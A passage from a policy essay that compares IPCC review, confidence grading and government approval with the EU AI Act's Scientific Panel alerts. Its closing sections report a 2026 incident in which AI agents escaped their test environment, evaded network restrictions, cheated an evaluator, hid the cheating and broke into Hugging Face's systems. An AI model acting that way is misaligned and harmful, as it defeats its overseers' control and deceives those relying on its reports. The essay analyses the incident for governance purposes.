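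In May 2011, the IPCC also adopted a protocol for handling possible errors. Anyone can report one to the secretariat, which logs it and passes it to the current leaders of the working group. If they think it may need action, they consult the original authors, who draft a correction if they agree there is a mistake. If the authors disagree, a small group reviews the text and, if necessary, a committee of at least three experts who had no part in the report then reviews it too. Appointing each group can take two months and its review another two, so a disputed error could take more than eight months to resolve. If there is still no agreement, the IPCC publishes a "contested erratum".

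The protocol covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had. It excludes new research and differences of opinion.

### Grading a claim about one AI model

Suppose that some members of the Scientific Panel want to warn that a new model gives serious help to attackers. The claim is too vague to grade, so they define "serious help" as at least doubling the share of beginners who manage to break into a practice copy of a company's network. They have three invented tests to go on:

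- The company gave 20 beginners the model and another 20 only a search engine. Of those with the model, 12 succeeded, against 4 of the others.
- The company also ran the model without human help on 20 hacking exercises. It completed 15, against 6 for its predecessor.
- A university repeated the experiment with beginners on a smaller scale. With the model 5 out of 10 succeeded, and without it 3 out of 10.

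All three tests found effects in the same direction, but they are not three independent lines of evidence because the same company ran two of them. The exercises also don't measure help to beginners. The success rate tripled in the company's experiment and rose by two-thirds in the university's, where the difference was two people. Pooling the two experiments gives 17 successes out of 30 against 7 out of 30, or about 2.4 times as many, but two-thirds of those participants were in the company's experiment.

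The tests involved beginners on a practice network, so they also don't directly show a risk at Union level, which is what Article 90 covers. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should grade a finding separately from any other finding it depends on, so the members split their claim into parts.

| Finding | Evidence | Agreement | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives beginners some help | Limited | High | Medium confidence |
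| It at least doubles their success rate | Limited | Medium | Low confidence |
| Attackers will use it to do serious damage in several EU countries | Limited | Low | No confidence level |

Other experts might assign low confidence to the finding of some help, given how small the tests were. The members do not have high confidence in any of the findings, so none qualifies for a likelihood term.

A graded alert would show the AI Office where the case is weak. Officials could order a larger test to measure the size of the effect, without first spending a week establishing that the model helps at all. A traceable account with the test logs attached would also leave officials with fewer questions. In the invented alert of January 2027, a late request for logs moved the AI Office's deadline by 20 days.

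Grading could also help the members reach 31 votes. A member who does not believe that the model doubles the success rate could still vote for an alert that grades that finding as low confidence. Without grades, the drafters would have to weaken the claim or lose the vote.

"Low confidence" means only that the evidence is limited, but a busy official may read it as "low risk". A finding about a severe danger can easily meet the Act's test of "reason to suspect" even when confidence in it is low, and the alert should make that explicit.

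### Where the grading strains

Climate scientists grade findings about one planet that thousands of people have studied for decades. An AI alert would often concern a model released only a few weeks earlier and draw on two or three tests. On the IPCC's scale, the evidence for nearly every such alert would be "limited", whether or not the danger was real, so the grade would not be much use for telling alerts apart.

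Agreement is similarly hard to judge from a few tests. Three tests could agree by luck, which is much less likely when hundreds of studies show high agreement. The tests may also share a flaw, for example if the university used exercises that the company had designed. And if the provider later updates its model, the earlier results may not fully apply to the new version.

When governments asked the IPCC in 2015 for a special report on 1.5°C of warming, too few studies compared that level with 2°C. The IPCC called on researchers to produce more before a cut-off date and published the report in 2018. Livingston recounts in *Reports* that the lack of literature still limited what the report could cover. The Scientific Panel can't wait three years for new studies, but its members can run tests themselves.

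The rule on sources fits AI badly too. AI companies publish many test results on their own websites, often as blog posts, and a literal ban on blogs would exclude some of the best evidence. The panel would do better to ask who ran a test, whether they described the method and whether anyone else can repeat it. The ban on personal communications makes more sense. A call from a worried employee is a good reason to test a model, but the panel should not present it as a result. Confidential company documents are harder to handle, because IPCC reviewers can ask to see any source, while the panel may not be free to share what a company has given it.

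Numerical probabilities would solve part of the grading problem. The InterAcademy Council recommended formal expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for probabilities. In the example, 12 members who know cybersecurity could each privately estimate the chance that the model at least doubles beginners' success rate. If the middle estimate was 60% and the estimates ranged from 25% to 85%, the AI Office would learn far more from those figures than from the words "low confidence". This would depart from IPCC practice, in which authors should have high confidence before they state a probability. I think that is right for a warning, as long as the alert includes the full range and makes clear that the numbers are judgements.

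### What the panel could use within weeks

Collecting private judgements before discussion takes an afternoon. Tracing every source to its origin might take a day or two for an alert with ten sources, and would have caught the 1999 interview. For the grades and the traceable account, the drafters mostly need to write down what they have already argued about.

The review editor is probably the most valuable practice to copy. The drafters could send their text to a dozen members and one or two outsiders for a few days, and a member who had not helped to write it could list the most serious objections. The drafters would have to answer each one in writing. This is manageable with a few dozen comments, and many of the reviewers would also vote later.

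The review editor should not have a veto, because one member could then block an alert that 31 others supported. Attaching unanswered objections to the alert would be enough, and would fit the IPCC's practice of recording scientifically valid views that differ from the consensus. The panel could do all this informally, whereas a formal rule would need the secretariat's agreement.

Scoping meetings, worldwide calls for reviewers and a separate round for governments would take too long for an alert on AI risk. Publishing drafts, comments and replies is feasible, but only after the provider has fixed the problem and only if the Commission cooperates.

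The error protocol needs the biggest change. Eight months is far too long to correct a warning about a product on sale. The panel should correct an alert when new evidence arrives, as well as when it has made a mistake. If the university repeated its test with 200 beginners and found no effect, the panel should tell the AI Office within days.

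## Government approval: a source of authority or a route to capture

After scientists finish an IPCC report, governments must approve its summary sentence by sentence. A qualified alert, by contrast, goes to the Commission in the panel's own words. Researchers and participants have documented in some detail how government approval affects a text, which can help in judging whether alerts are better off without it.

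### Approving the summary, accepting the chapters

The IPCC endorses different parts of a report in different ways. Governments give "approval" to the Summary for Policymakers, which means they have discussed and agreed every line. They give "acceptance" to the chapters, which means they agree, without a line-by-line discussion, that the chapters present a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of the subject. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters. Once governments have approved the summary, the authors can change the chapters only to correct minor slips or to make them consistent with the summary, and they must list any changes made for consistency in writing.

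*The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how a session works. Sessions usually last about five days. Staff project the text onto a screen, the section's authors join the chair on the podium, and delegates raise their country's flag to speak. If a dispute drags on, the chair sends it to a smaller "contact group", where the objecting governments work on the wording with the authors. The full session can still reject what the group agrees.

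The authors judge whether each proposed change fits the chapters and can refuse any that does not, so they can keep false statements out of the summary. But they cannot make governments keep a true one. The Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* explains that the session can delete text if there is no consensus on it.

A government that objects alone at an IPCC approval session risks having its dissent recorded in a footnote. In 1995, Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection when it would have been the only country named in the footnote.

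### What happens to the text

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the final versions of eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments with the drafts that governments received for comment. All eight grew, by between 17% and 53%. In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 to 10,518 words.

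Mach and colleagues also classified every revision to the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change. Of the 886 revisions, the summary's authors made 598 before the session, after reading governments' written comments. The other 288 came during the session, and were more often about policy relevance (15% of the stated purposes, against 6% for the earlier revisions) and less often about scientific rigour (10% against 18%). Mach and colleagues had worked on the summary and judged the purpose of each revision themselves, so the classification is weaker evidence than the word counts.

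Politically sensitive passages also often grew. A passage on cumulative emissions in the 2013 summary on physical science grew from 145 to 275 words, even though China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the topic. It was reportedly the last part that governments approved. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea of a carbon budget spread, the summary's authors had noticed signs of this resistance beforehand and prepared for it.

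By contrast, the 2014 summary on limiting climate change lost three figures and ten panels of figures, all showing emissions by region or income group, and its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 to 233 words. For a body that issues warnings, these exceptions matter more than the average, because a government has little reason to contest most sentences in a report, and the sentence it wants to remove may be the one readers most need.

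### Berlin, April 2014

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) covers the session that made those cuts. The draft sorted countries into four World Bank income groups and showed how each group's emissions had grown. The authors argued that income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed, and that using four groups would keep the poorest countries visible, since their emissions were still low.

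Several developing countries objected that income did not "capture history", meaning that it hid how much rich countries had emitted in the past, and that sorting countries by income at a single point in time would bias the results. These are reasonable points about method, but opponents also said openly that negotiators would use the summary in talks on a new climate treaty, where countries were already divided into developed and developing. Diego Pacheco, the head of Bolivia's delegation, told reporters that developing countries feared the graphs would help industrialised countries change the terms of the debate, according to Business Insider's *We're Probably Doomed On Climate*.

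A contact group met over three days. Some countries suggested a footnote saying that the groups had no meaning outside the IPCC, but others rejected it as insufficient. The authors then offered to remove the word "income" from the section except in one footnote, but this also failed. On the Friday evening, the co-chair Ottmar Edenhofer proposed deleting the figures, and the session agreed. It then deleted the related paragraphs because nobody could find wording that everyone would accept.

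One country asked that the summary at least refer readers to the chapters the deleted material came from. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others opposed this, and two existing references to those chapters were also removed. This is hard to explain as a disagreement about method, since the references made no claim about emissions.

At about 10 pm that same night, governments in the full session reached the section on international cooperation and soon sent it to a contact group, which had two hours to find acceptable text. The economist Stavins, one of the two lead authors responsible for the section, describes this in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) and estimates that the group deleted almost 75% of the section. Mach and colleagues, measuring from an earlier draft, found a cut of 66%.

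According to Stavins, who did not blame any particular country, nearly all the delegates in the group treated text as unacceptable if it did not suit their position in the climate talks. Several of them were negotiators in those talks, and these negotiators were being asked to approve an assessment of research on their own work. Stavins called this an "irreconcilable conflict of interest".

The working group's three co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They pointed out that the authors had also agreed to the final text, and said it was scientifically credible even if scientists would have liked a broader consensus. This is a fair defence of the text's accuracy but a weaker defence of its completeness, because the authors agreed in the small hours of the last day, when the alternative was probably no section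 at all.

Stavins and the co-chairs agreed that everything cut from the short summary remained in the chapters and the Technical Summary, a longer summary that governments do not approve line by line. Some authors also published the deleted figures in *Science*. Researchers therefore lost no information, but ministers and journalists are much more likely to read the short summary.

Some governments accepted even the chapters only with reservations. *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (Raman, 2014) lists twelve that put theirs on record. Saudi Arabia said it would not consider itself bound by the income groups. The twelve also included the Maldives and the Bahamas, low-lying island states with much to lose from climate change, so oil interests explain only part of the dispute.

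### Which governments shape the wording

More than 100 governments typically attend the session to approve an assessment's final summary, but Hughes found that only about 30 are very active. In the three working group sessions of the sixth assessment, the EU and its member states made 24% of the recorded interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%. Many countries send a single delegate, who cannot attend two contact groups at once.

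Saudi delegations have often used the approval procedure skilfully. In 1995 they stayed away from a contact group and then objected to the text it produced. During the same session, they exchanged notes with Don Pearlman, a lobbyist for the fossil fuel industry. Companies have no vote at the IPCC, but a sympathetic government can raise their objections for them.

Governments have also bargained over how confidently findings are stated. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken the finding that human emissions had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but the published summary kept "very likely". At another session that year, an author reportedly walked out after objections from the same two countries lowered the stated certainty of a finding, though accounts differ.

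By the sixth assessment, Saudi Arabia had shifted its objections to the remedies. Hughes counted seven recorded attempts in one session to add "unabated" to text about cutting emissions. The word would leave room for fossil fuels with carbon capture. The summary grew from 31 pages to 53. Mach and colleagues thought that added text often made summaries more useful, while Hughes suspects that some governments wanted this one to be harder to use, and both could be right about different pages.

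Some governments use the sessions to defend the science. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together made 6% of the interventions in the sixth assessment, often in support of the authors.

A leak in October 2021 contained over 32,000 submissions to the sixth assessment's authors from governments, companies and others, according to Mining Technology. Greenpeace's *Fossil fuel producing countries pushing back against climate action* reported that Australia, Saudi Arabia and the oil exporters' organisation OPEC wanted to delete or weaken a conclusion about rapidly phasing out fossil fuels. Brazil and Argentina, both large beef producers, asked the authors to remove statements that eating less meat and dairy would help the climate, according to DW's *Leaks show attempts to water down UN climate report*.

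The Australian government called the claims of interference "categorically false", according to SBS's *Australia rejects leaked claims it lobbied to change major UN climate report*. The documents were comments on a draft. The IPCC invites such comments, and authors can reject them. They are good evidence of what changes governments wanted, but not of whether those changes were made.

### Is approval worth it?

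Supporters argue that governments find it harder to dismiss findings they have agreed to. The IPCC says that government endorsement underpins a report's authority, and that the authors' presence keeps any changes consistent with the science. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who helped write the 2014 report, warned in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014) that shielding the process from governments would probably make it less relevant to policy. They wanted to keep government approval because it distinguishes IPCC reports from ordinary technical reports.

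One sentence from Berlin supports them. The draft said that most of the growth in emissions between 2000 and 2010 came from burning fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia wanted to remove the words "fossil fuels" and cover four decades instead of one. The approved sentence attributes about 78% of the growth since 1970, and a similar share between 2000 and 2010, to fossil fuels and industrial processes. Saudi Arabia got its longer period, but it also approved the attribution to fossil fuels.

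How far approval binds a government is less certain. In December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C at the UN climate talks, although governments had approved its summary two months earlier. Supporters of approval can reply that the report was still influential, and Hughes agrees that it helped establish 1.5°C as a serious target for research and negotiation.

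Critics think the drawbacks of government approval outweigh its benefits. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) reports that David Victor, another author of the 2014 report, complained that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on. A consensus rule also encourages vague wording, because fewer governments have a reason to object to a vague sentence. The best response is that the chapters remain available, so anyone can check what governments removed.

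For climate reports, supporters of government approval probably have the better case. Cutting emissions requires nearly 200 governments to cooperate for decades, and it is worth losing some sentences from the summary to get them to agree on the rest. But this approach depends on having time to negotiate and a full report that keeps whatever the summary loses, and an alert has neither.

### Politics after the alert

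Under the AI Act, no government can change the wording of an alert. The AI Board can comment on it, but only the Commission decides whether to act.

Under the AI Act, governments do not approve the Scientific Panel's alerts. This removes political influence from the text of an alert, but not from the response to it. After governments approve an IPCC report, they decide at climate talks and at home what to do about its findings, so one government can act on a report that another ignores. The Commission alone decides how to respond to an alert. If it closes one, no national government can take over its powers to evaluate or restrict the model.

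Influence at this stage is also harder to see. A delegate in Berlin who wanted a sentence removed had to ask in front of other governments and the authors. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin named the countries that spoke in the full session, but not those that spoke in contact groups. If a minister phones a commissioner to say that an investigation would upset trade talks, there may be no record. The minister would not have to dispute the evidence, because an official could fully accept an alert and still decide that it is a bad time to act.

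The Commission could also influence the panel before anyone writes an alert, through its power over appointments. Leaving governments out of the drafting does not protect against that.

Still, there are good reasons to leave the political decision until after the scientists have written their assessment. Restricting a model that millions of people use has drawbacks, and somebody accountable has to weigh them. Officials who are free to decide against acting have less need to weaken the scientific findings first. If the model later caused harm, a parliamentary inquiry could compare what the panel wrote with what the Commission did. If officials had negotiated the text, the inquiry would first have to work out which words were the scientists' own.

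That comparison is possible only if people outside the Commission know that the alert exists, and they may never hear of one that the AI Office closes. So the Act moves political influence to a less visible stage, and the remedy is to make that stage more visible. Giving governments a say over the wording would leave the Commission's decision just as private.

### An alert that needs 27 signatures

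Suppose the Act required all 27 member states to approve alerts under the IPCC's rules. In the hypothetical alert of February 2027, the panel might write: "In two of five laboratory attempts, Company A's model broke into a controller used by water utilities in nine member states."

The government of the country where Company A has its European headquarters asks to leave out Company A's name until the company has replied. Another government would prefer "some member states" to "nine" because it does not want to alarm its citizens. A third points out that real utilities have other defences and that five attempts are not many. After two days, the text reads: "Under laboratory conditions, an advanced AI model may in some cases be able to gain access to certain industrial equipment."

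The new sentence is true, so the panel could not reject it as inaccurate. But it no longer identifies the model, which makes it useless as an alert because Article 90 requires a "concrete identifiable risk". An IPCC reader could look up the missing details in a chapter. The panel might attach test logs to an alert, but the governments would presumably want the same details removed from those.

Governments could also block an alert outright. If each of the 27 had a 5% chance of objecting, independently of the others, an alert would avoid any objection only about a quarter of the time. Real objections would not be independent, and a government might drop one to avoid standing alone. But the chance of the provider's home government objecting would be far above 5%. In Berlin, governments could not even agree to say that ten countries had produced about 70% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels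 and industry in 2010, which is a less specific claim than an alert about one company.

The provider's nationality would also start to matter. A government might approve an alert about a foreign company but resist an equally well-supported alert about a domestic one. It might also resist an alert about an American company for fear of tariffs. Providers could lobby all 27 governments, and under a consensus rule they would need to persuade only one to block an alert.

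Approval would also take time, and the AI Office has only two weeks to decide on an alert. Officials in 27 capitals would need the draft in advance, with enough technical detail to judge it. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and leaking details of how to break into a water utility would be more dangerous than leaking an early draft of a climate report.

Even so, endorsement by national governments might make the Commission more willing to restrict a large company's model despite the risk of a lawsuit and a trade dispute. A company would also find it harder to dismiss the alert as the opinion of 31 experts. A majority vote would give the Commission much of this support without letting one country block the alert. But it would still take time and share sensitive details more widely, and governments could weaken the wording to win votes.

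It would be better for governments to endorse the Commission's response to an alert than to approve the alert itself. They could support a restriction they think is proportionate without having to certify a hacking test. In an emergency, the Commission could act first and seek their support afterwards. The UN's scientific panel on AI also reports without governments approving its text, so an alert sent without their approval would hardly be unusual.

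Governments that disagree with an alert should still be able to say so. The twelve countries in Berlin recorded their objections without changing the chapters. The AI Board could do the same through its right to give an opinion, provided the Commission shows the Board every alert, including those the Commission intends to close. The opinion would be filed with the alert, and the panel's wording would stay as its members voted for it.

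## Fixed reporting cycles and the speed of AI development

The Scientific Panel can send an alert at any time. The IPCC publishes on a timetable set by its member governments, which have failed since January 2024 to agree on one for its next three main reports. Even with a timetable, the IPCC's review rules make it impossible to include new evidence in a formal report within weeks.

### Six assessments in 33 years

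The latest IPCC cycle took longer than the five to seven years usually cited. According to *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025), the IPCC completed its assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, so the gap between them has grown from five years to nine. The sixth cycle took about eight years, from the election of its leaders in 2015 to the final report in March 2023.

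Each IPCC assessment comes out in instalments. In the sixth, governments accepted the volume on physical science in August 2021, the one on impacts in February 2022 and the one on limiting climate change that spring. The synthesis report followed almost a year later, so ministers who waited for it were reading physical science that had been completed 19 months earlier.

Special reports are supposed to fill the gaps between the IPCC's regular assessments. At a meeting in 2016, the IPCC agreed to write three, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on oceans and ice. It finished the first in 2018 and the other two in 2019. At the same 2016 meeting, it promised a special report on cities for the following cycle. Governments agreed the outline of that report in mid-2024, and the IPCC (2026) has scheduled publication for March 2027, about two years and seven months after the outline and nearly 11 years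 after the promise.

### Counting the weeks of review

Much of this time goes on writing, but the review rounds alone take months. Under the IPCC's procedures, experts normally get eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and never less than six. Governments and experts then get at least eight weeks to comment on the second draft. Only governments comment in the last round, on the summary, and the eight-week minimum appears to apply there too. The three rounds therefore take at least 24 weeks, or 22 if the IPCC shortens the first to six, not counting time to write, revise or hold the approval session.

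The IPCC's quickest formal product is a technical paper, which governments do not have to approve. It still needs two rounds of review of at least four weeks each. More importantly, it can be based only on the text of existing IPCC reports, the studies those reports relied on, and the models and scenarios behind them. A technical paper therefore could not include an alarming result that a laboratory published last month.

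| IPCC product | Minimum review | Total | Can it include new evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment or special report | 8 + 8 + 8 weeks | 24 weeks | Yes |
| Synthesis report | 8 + 8 weeks | 16 weeks | No, it combines the cycle's other reports |
| Technical paper | 4 + 4 weeks | 8 weeks | No |

Member governments can shorten the review periods for full reports only when they meet, which is normally about twice a year. A request to cut six weeks from a review might wait six months if it just missed a session.

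The IPCC has one less formal outlet. It can hold a workshop or expert meeting on new research and publish the proceedings, with a prominent notice that they have not gone through formal IPCC review. This is fairly close to a qualified alert, since experts give their current views and readers know these have not been fully checked. But governments have to approve the meeting in advance, so it is no use in an emergency either.

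Long reviews do little harm in a body that studies the climate. Carbon dioxide traps heat in the same way at the end of a review as at the beginning, and a six-month delay rarely changes what a government should do. The reviews also catch mistakes. Their length becomes a problem only when the subject can change before the review is finished.

### A timetable that governments cannot agree

Governments disagree about whether three volumes of the IPCC's current cycle should appear in time for the second "global stocktake", the formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement, which ends at the UN climate summit in late 2028. In October 2026 they met in Addis Ababa and failed to settle this for the sixth meeting in a row (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session and called it a "profound disappointment".

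Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes by 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that they believe a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, lighten the burden of review, allow time to address research gaps and let more people take part.

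The objection to finishing in 2028 has some merit, because the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025 and they would have about three years at most. The argument that a faster timetable would burden the countries with the fewest officials to read drafts is weaker, because those countries are largely the ones asking for it.

*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out the four timetable options that remained after delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the list from seven. Two would finish all three volumes by September or October 2028. Another would delay the volume on limiting climate change until February 2029, and the slowest would publish the impacts volume in April 2029 and the volume on limiting climate change in July 2029. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so only the physical science volume would be ready for it under any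 option. The other two could at best inform the summit.

The slowest option would also leave less time for the synthesis report, which must follow the three volumes and be ready by late 2029, according to the IPCC's *Progress with timeline of AR7*. That step would have about five months, including 16 weeks for review, compared with 11 months in the previous cycle.

The dispute extended to the budget. At the 2025 session in Lima, Saudi Arabia asked to delete two paragraphs that only took note of budgets for later years, arguing that they would prejudge the timetable. India suggested that governments instead "note the presentation" of those budgets. By October 2026, governments had not agreed on a budget for 2027, and the money for planned work was due to run out at the end of the year.

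When governments met again online, they agreed a 2027 budget on 4 December but put off talks on the timetable until a March session in Singapore, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading" and said that work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

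In April, Skea had told Carbon Brief that publishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later date have now got one without anybody agreeing to it. Delay matters to the question of capture because the authors' right to refuse false statements does not prevent it. A government can keep objecting to a calendar without disputing any finding.

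The Scientific Panel does not face this danger, because nobody has to approve a date before it sends an alert. The nearest equivalent is the AI Office's power to restart its two-week deadline by asking for more information.

### How fast AI moves by comparison

The second International AI Safety Report, an assessment by independent experts, came out in February 2026. At a session about it that month, its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described what had changed since the first edition a year earlier, and he now put a different risk first. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he singled out the rapid rise of AI agents that work for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with each other, which leaves people less able to oversee them.

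The second measure comes from the first report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, in July 2026. Le Poidevin reported that the panel found the complexity of the tasks AI can handle is doubling every four to seven months. The table below applies that rate to the length of several procedures.

| Procedure | Length | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
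| AI Office's deadline for an alert | 2 weeks | 1.05 times | 1.08 times |
| IPCC technical paper, review only | 8 weeks | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Full IPCC report, review only | 24 weeks | 1.7 times | 2.6 times |
| An annual report | 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| IPCC report on cities, from outline to publication | 31 months | 22 times | 215 times |

The bottom row is only illustrative, since the trend may not last 31 months. A model that can finish a job twice as long is also not automatically twice as harmful, and safeguards can improve in the meantime. But the top rows cover periods short enough for the trend to be a reasonable guide. They show that models are of roughly the same generation at the end of a two-week procedure as at its start, which may not be true of a 24-week review.

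A third measure is how quickly one danger turned into harm. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, saw models escaping their test environment in late May 2026 and let the evaluation run. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, on the weekend of 11 July. About six weeks passed between the first sign and the break-in, which is the shortest period the IPCC normally allows for a single round of expert comments.

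### From an "IPCC for AI" to two expert bodies

In October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, Mustafa Suleyman, Dario Amodei and others proposed an International Panel on AI Safety, similar to the IPCC. It would regularly and independently assess the state of AI, its risks and how soon they might arrive. The idea was sensible, though Suleyman then headed Inflection and Amodei headed Anthropic, AI companies whose products the panel would have had to judge.

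*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, an August 2024 paper by Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, argued that a single body would struggle both to represent the whole world and to keep up with the technology. It therefore favoured a broad, inclusive assessment led by the UN and a separate, narrower one on the risks of advanced AI, led by independent scientists, that could move faster.

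The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, runs on a faster cycle than the IPCC. It covers general-purpose AI, the same technology that the Scientific Panel monitors. An interim version came out in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before an international AI summit. A yearly report proved too slow, so two short "key updates" were added in October and November 2025, the first on capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second on safeguards.

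The EU, the UN, the OECD and about 30 countries nominated advisers to the report. These advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to include. Governments can therefore point out errors and argue for changes, as they do in the IPCC's written reviews, but they have no final session in which they can delete a paragraph.

The UN panel took longer to set up. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI. It must report every year and can publish thematic briefs on new issues in between. Governments influence the panel mainly through who sits on it, since its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). A UN technology office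 coordinates the panel's secretariat, which does not direct the scientific work.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) came out in July, about 11 months after the UN General Assembly created the panel, whereas the IPCC took two years to produce its first assessment. The UN panel's members also promised to update the report during the year instead of waiting for the next edition. They adopted the IPCC's rule that reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but not its practice of having governments negotiate the text.

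### The UN brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The UN panel first used its faster procedure on 21 September 2026, in a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. How long the brief took depends on which date is counted as the start.

| Event in 2026 | Date | Days until the brief |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sees models escaping their test environment | Late May | About 115 |
| The models break into Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | 72 |
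| OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | 21 July | 62 |
| News coverage of OpenAI's fuller report | 26 August | 26 |

The fairest starting point is 21 July, when OpenAI's role became public (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026), because outside scientists could not have assessed the role of its models before then. Sixty-two days from that date is very quick for an international body. An IPCC technical paper would have been in review for 56 of those days, and could not have mentioned the incident anyway. A full IPCC report, even if already written and sent out for review on 21 July, would still have been in review in late December.

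The brief is slow for a warning, however. By the time it appeared, the break-in was over, OpenAI had published two accounts of it, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had investigated it. The brief drew on all of these to give an expert explanation of an accident the field already knew about. It could hardly have appeared much sooner, because most of the evidence had to come from the companies.

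According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and compromised parts of two companies' systems, all without a person directing the individual steps.

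Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, said that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The brief found that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more worrying finding is that the way companies now train agents can give them aims that nobody intended, and that agents may then deliberately break safety rules and hide it. If so, better security will help only until the agents can understand it and plan around it.

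The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It says that stopping this incident does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents, but it does not treat that uncertainty as proof that they will lose it. It finds that the problem is shifting from models to agents, and that no company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt, but makes no recommendations.

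The UN panel saved time by publishing an "advance unedited version", with corrected versions to follow at the same address. This works well for a fast-moving subject, provided that readers notice when a new version changes something. The release date had less to do with the science than with the diplomatic calendar. World leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly that week, and Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the release.

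In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) asked why the UN panel had begun with this incident. In their view, the models did what OpenAI had built them to do, and the failure lay in the company's engineering and oversight. They objected that phrases such as "motivated reasoning" treat a model's written output as evidence of a mind. They would have preferred the panel to say more about corporate liability and less about contested catastrophes.

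Part of this seems unfair. The brief does criticise the security practices, and it states that the agents' behaviour follows from deliberate corporate choices. One can hold OpenAI fully responsible and still want to know why its agents tried to hide what they had done, because other companies train agents in similar ways. But the choice of case is a good question to raise. The incident was already famous, partly because OpenAI had disclosed it, and a panel that chooses its cases from the news will learn more about companies that disclose their accidents than about those that don't.

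### What a fixed date is still good for

A regular report gives a more balanced picture of risk than a series of briefs. It has to cover the whole list of risks, whether or not any of them has been in the news. It may find that one has become less serious, which nobody would issue an alert to announce. If experts publish only when they are worried, their record will look like steady bad news even in years when most things improve.

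A fixed date also avoids arguments about timing. When the Scientific Panel sends an alert the week before a trade summit or a company's stock market listing, somebody will ask why it chose that week, which nobody could reasonably ask about a report that comes out every July. But the IPCC's experience shows that a date protects authors in this way only if it doesn't have to be renegotiated for each report. The UN panel is safer in this respect because its mandate requires it to report annually.

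A regular report to the Scientific Panel would be most useful as a baseline. In the invented alert of January 2027, a new model broke into a water utility's controller in two of five attempts. On its own, that result is hard to interpret. Suppose a report from July 2026 had recorded that the leading models succeeded in 2% of attempts at the same test. If the new model were no better, it would have about a 1 in 260 chance of succeeding at least twice in five attempts, so the result would be quite strong evidence that something had changed.

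If the leading models had already succeeded 30% of the time, the chance would be 47%, and the test would provide almost no information about this model in particular. The danger to water utilities would then be greater, but it would be wrong to single out one company for a problem across the whole industry, so the finding would belong in a general report.

Baselines in AI go out of date quickly. On the UN panel's estimate, task complexity would have grown by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.8 in the six months from July to January. Success rates may not rise at the same pace, but if the usual rate had gone from 2% to 6%, the chance of two successes in five would be about 3% instead of 0.4%. The alert would still be worth sending, but the members would have less reason to be confident in it. A baseline updated yearly would probably be too old by its final months.

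Regular reports also give people a reason to wait. An official who receives a worrying alert in May can propose waiting for the July report. A company that knows the cut-off date for evidence can release its model a week later, so that the report doesn't cover it. The Scientific Panel should therefore never delay an alert because a report is forthcoming, whether its own or another body's.

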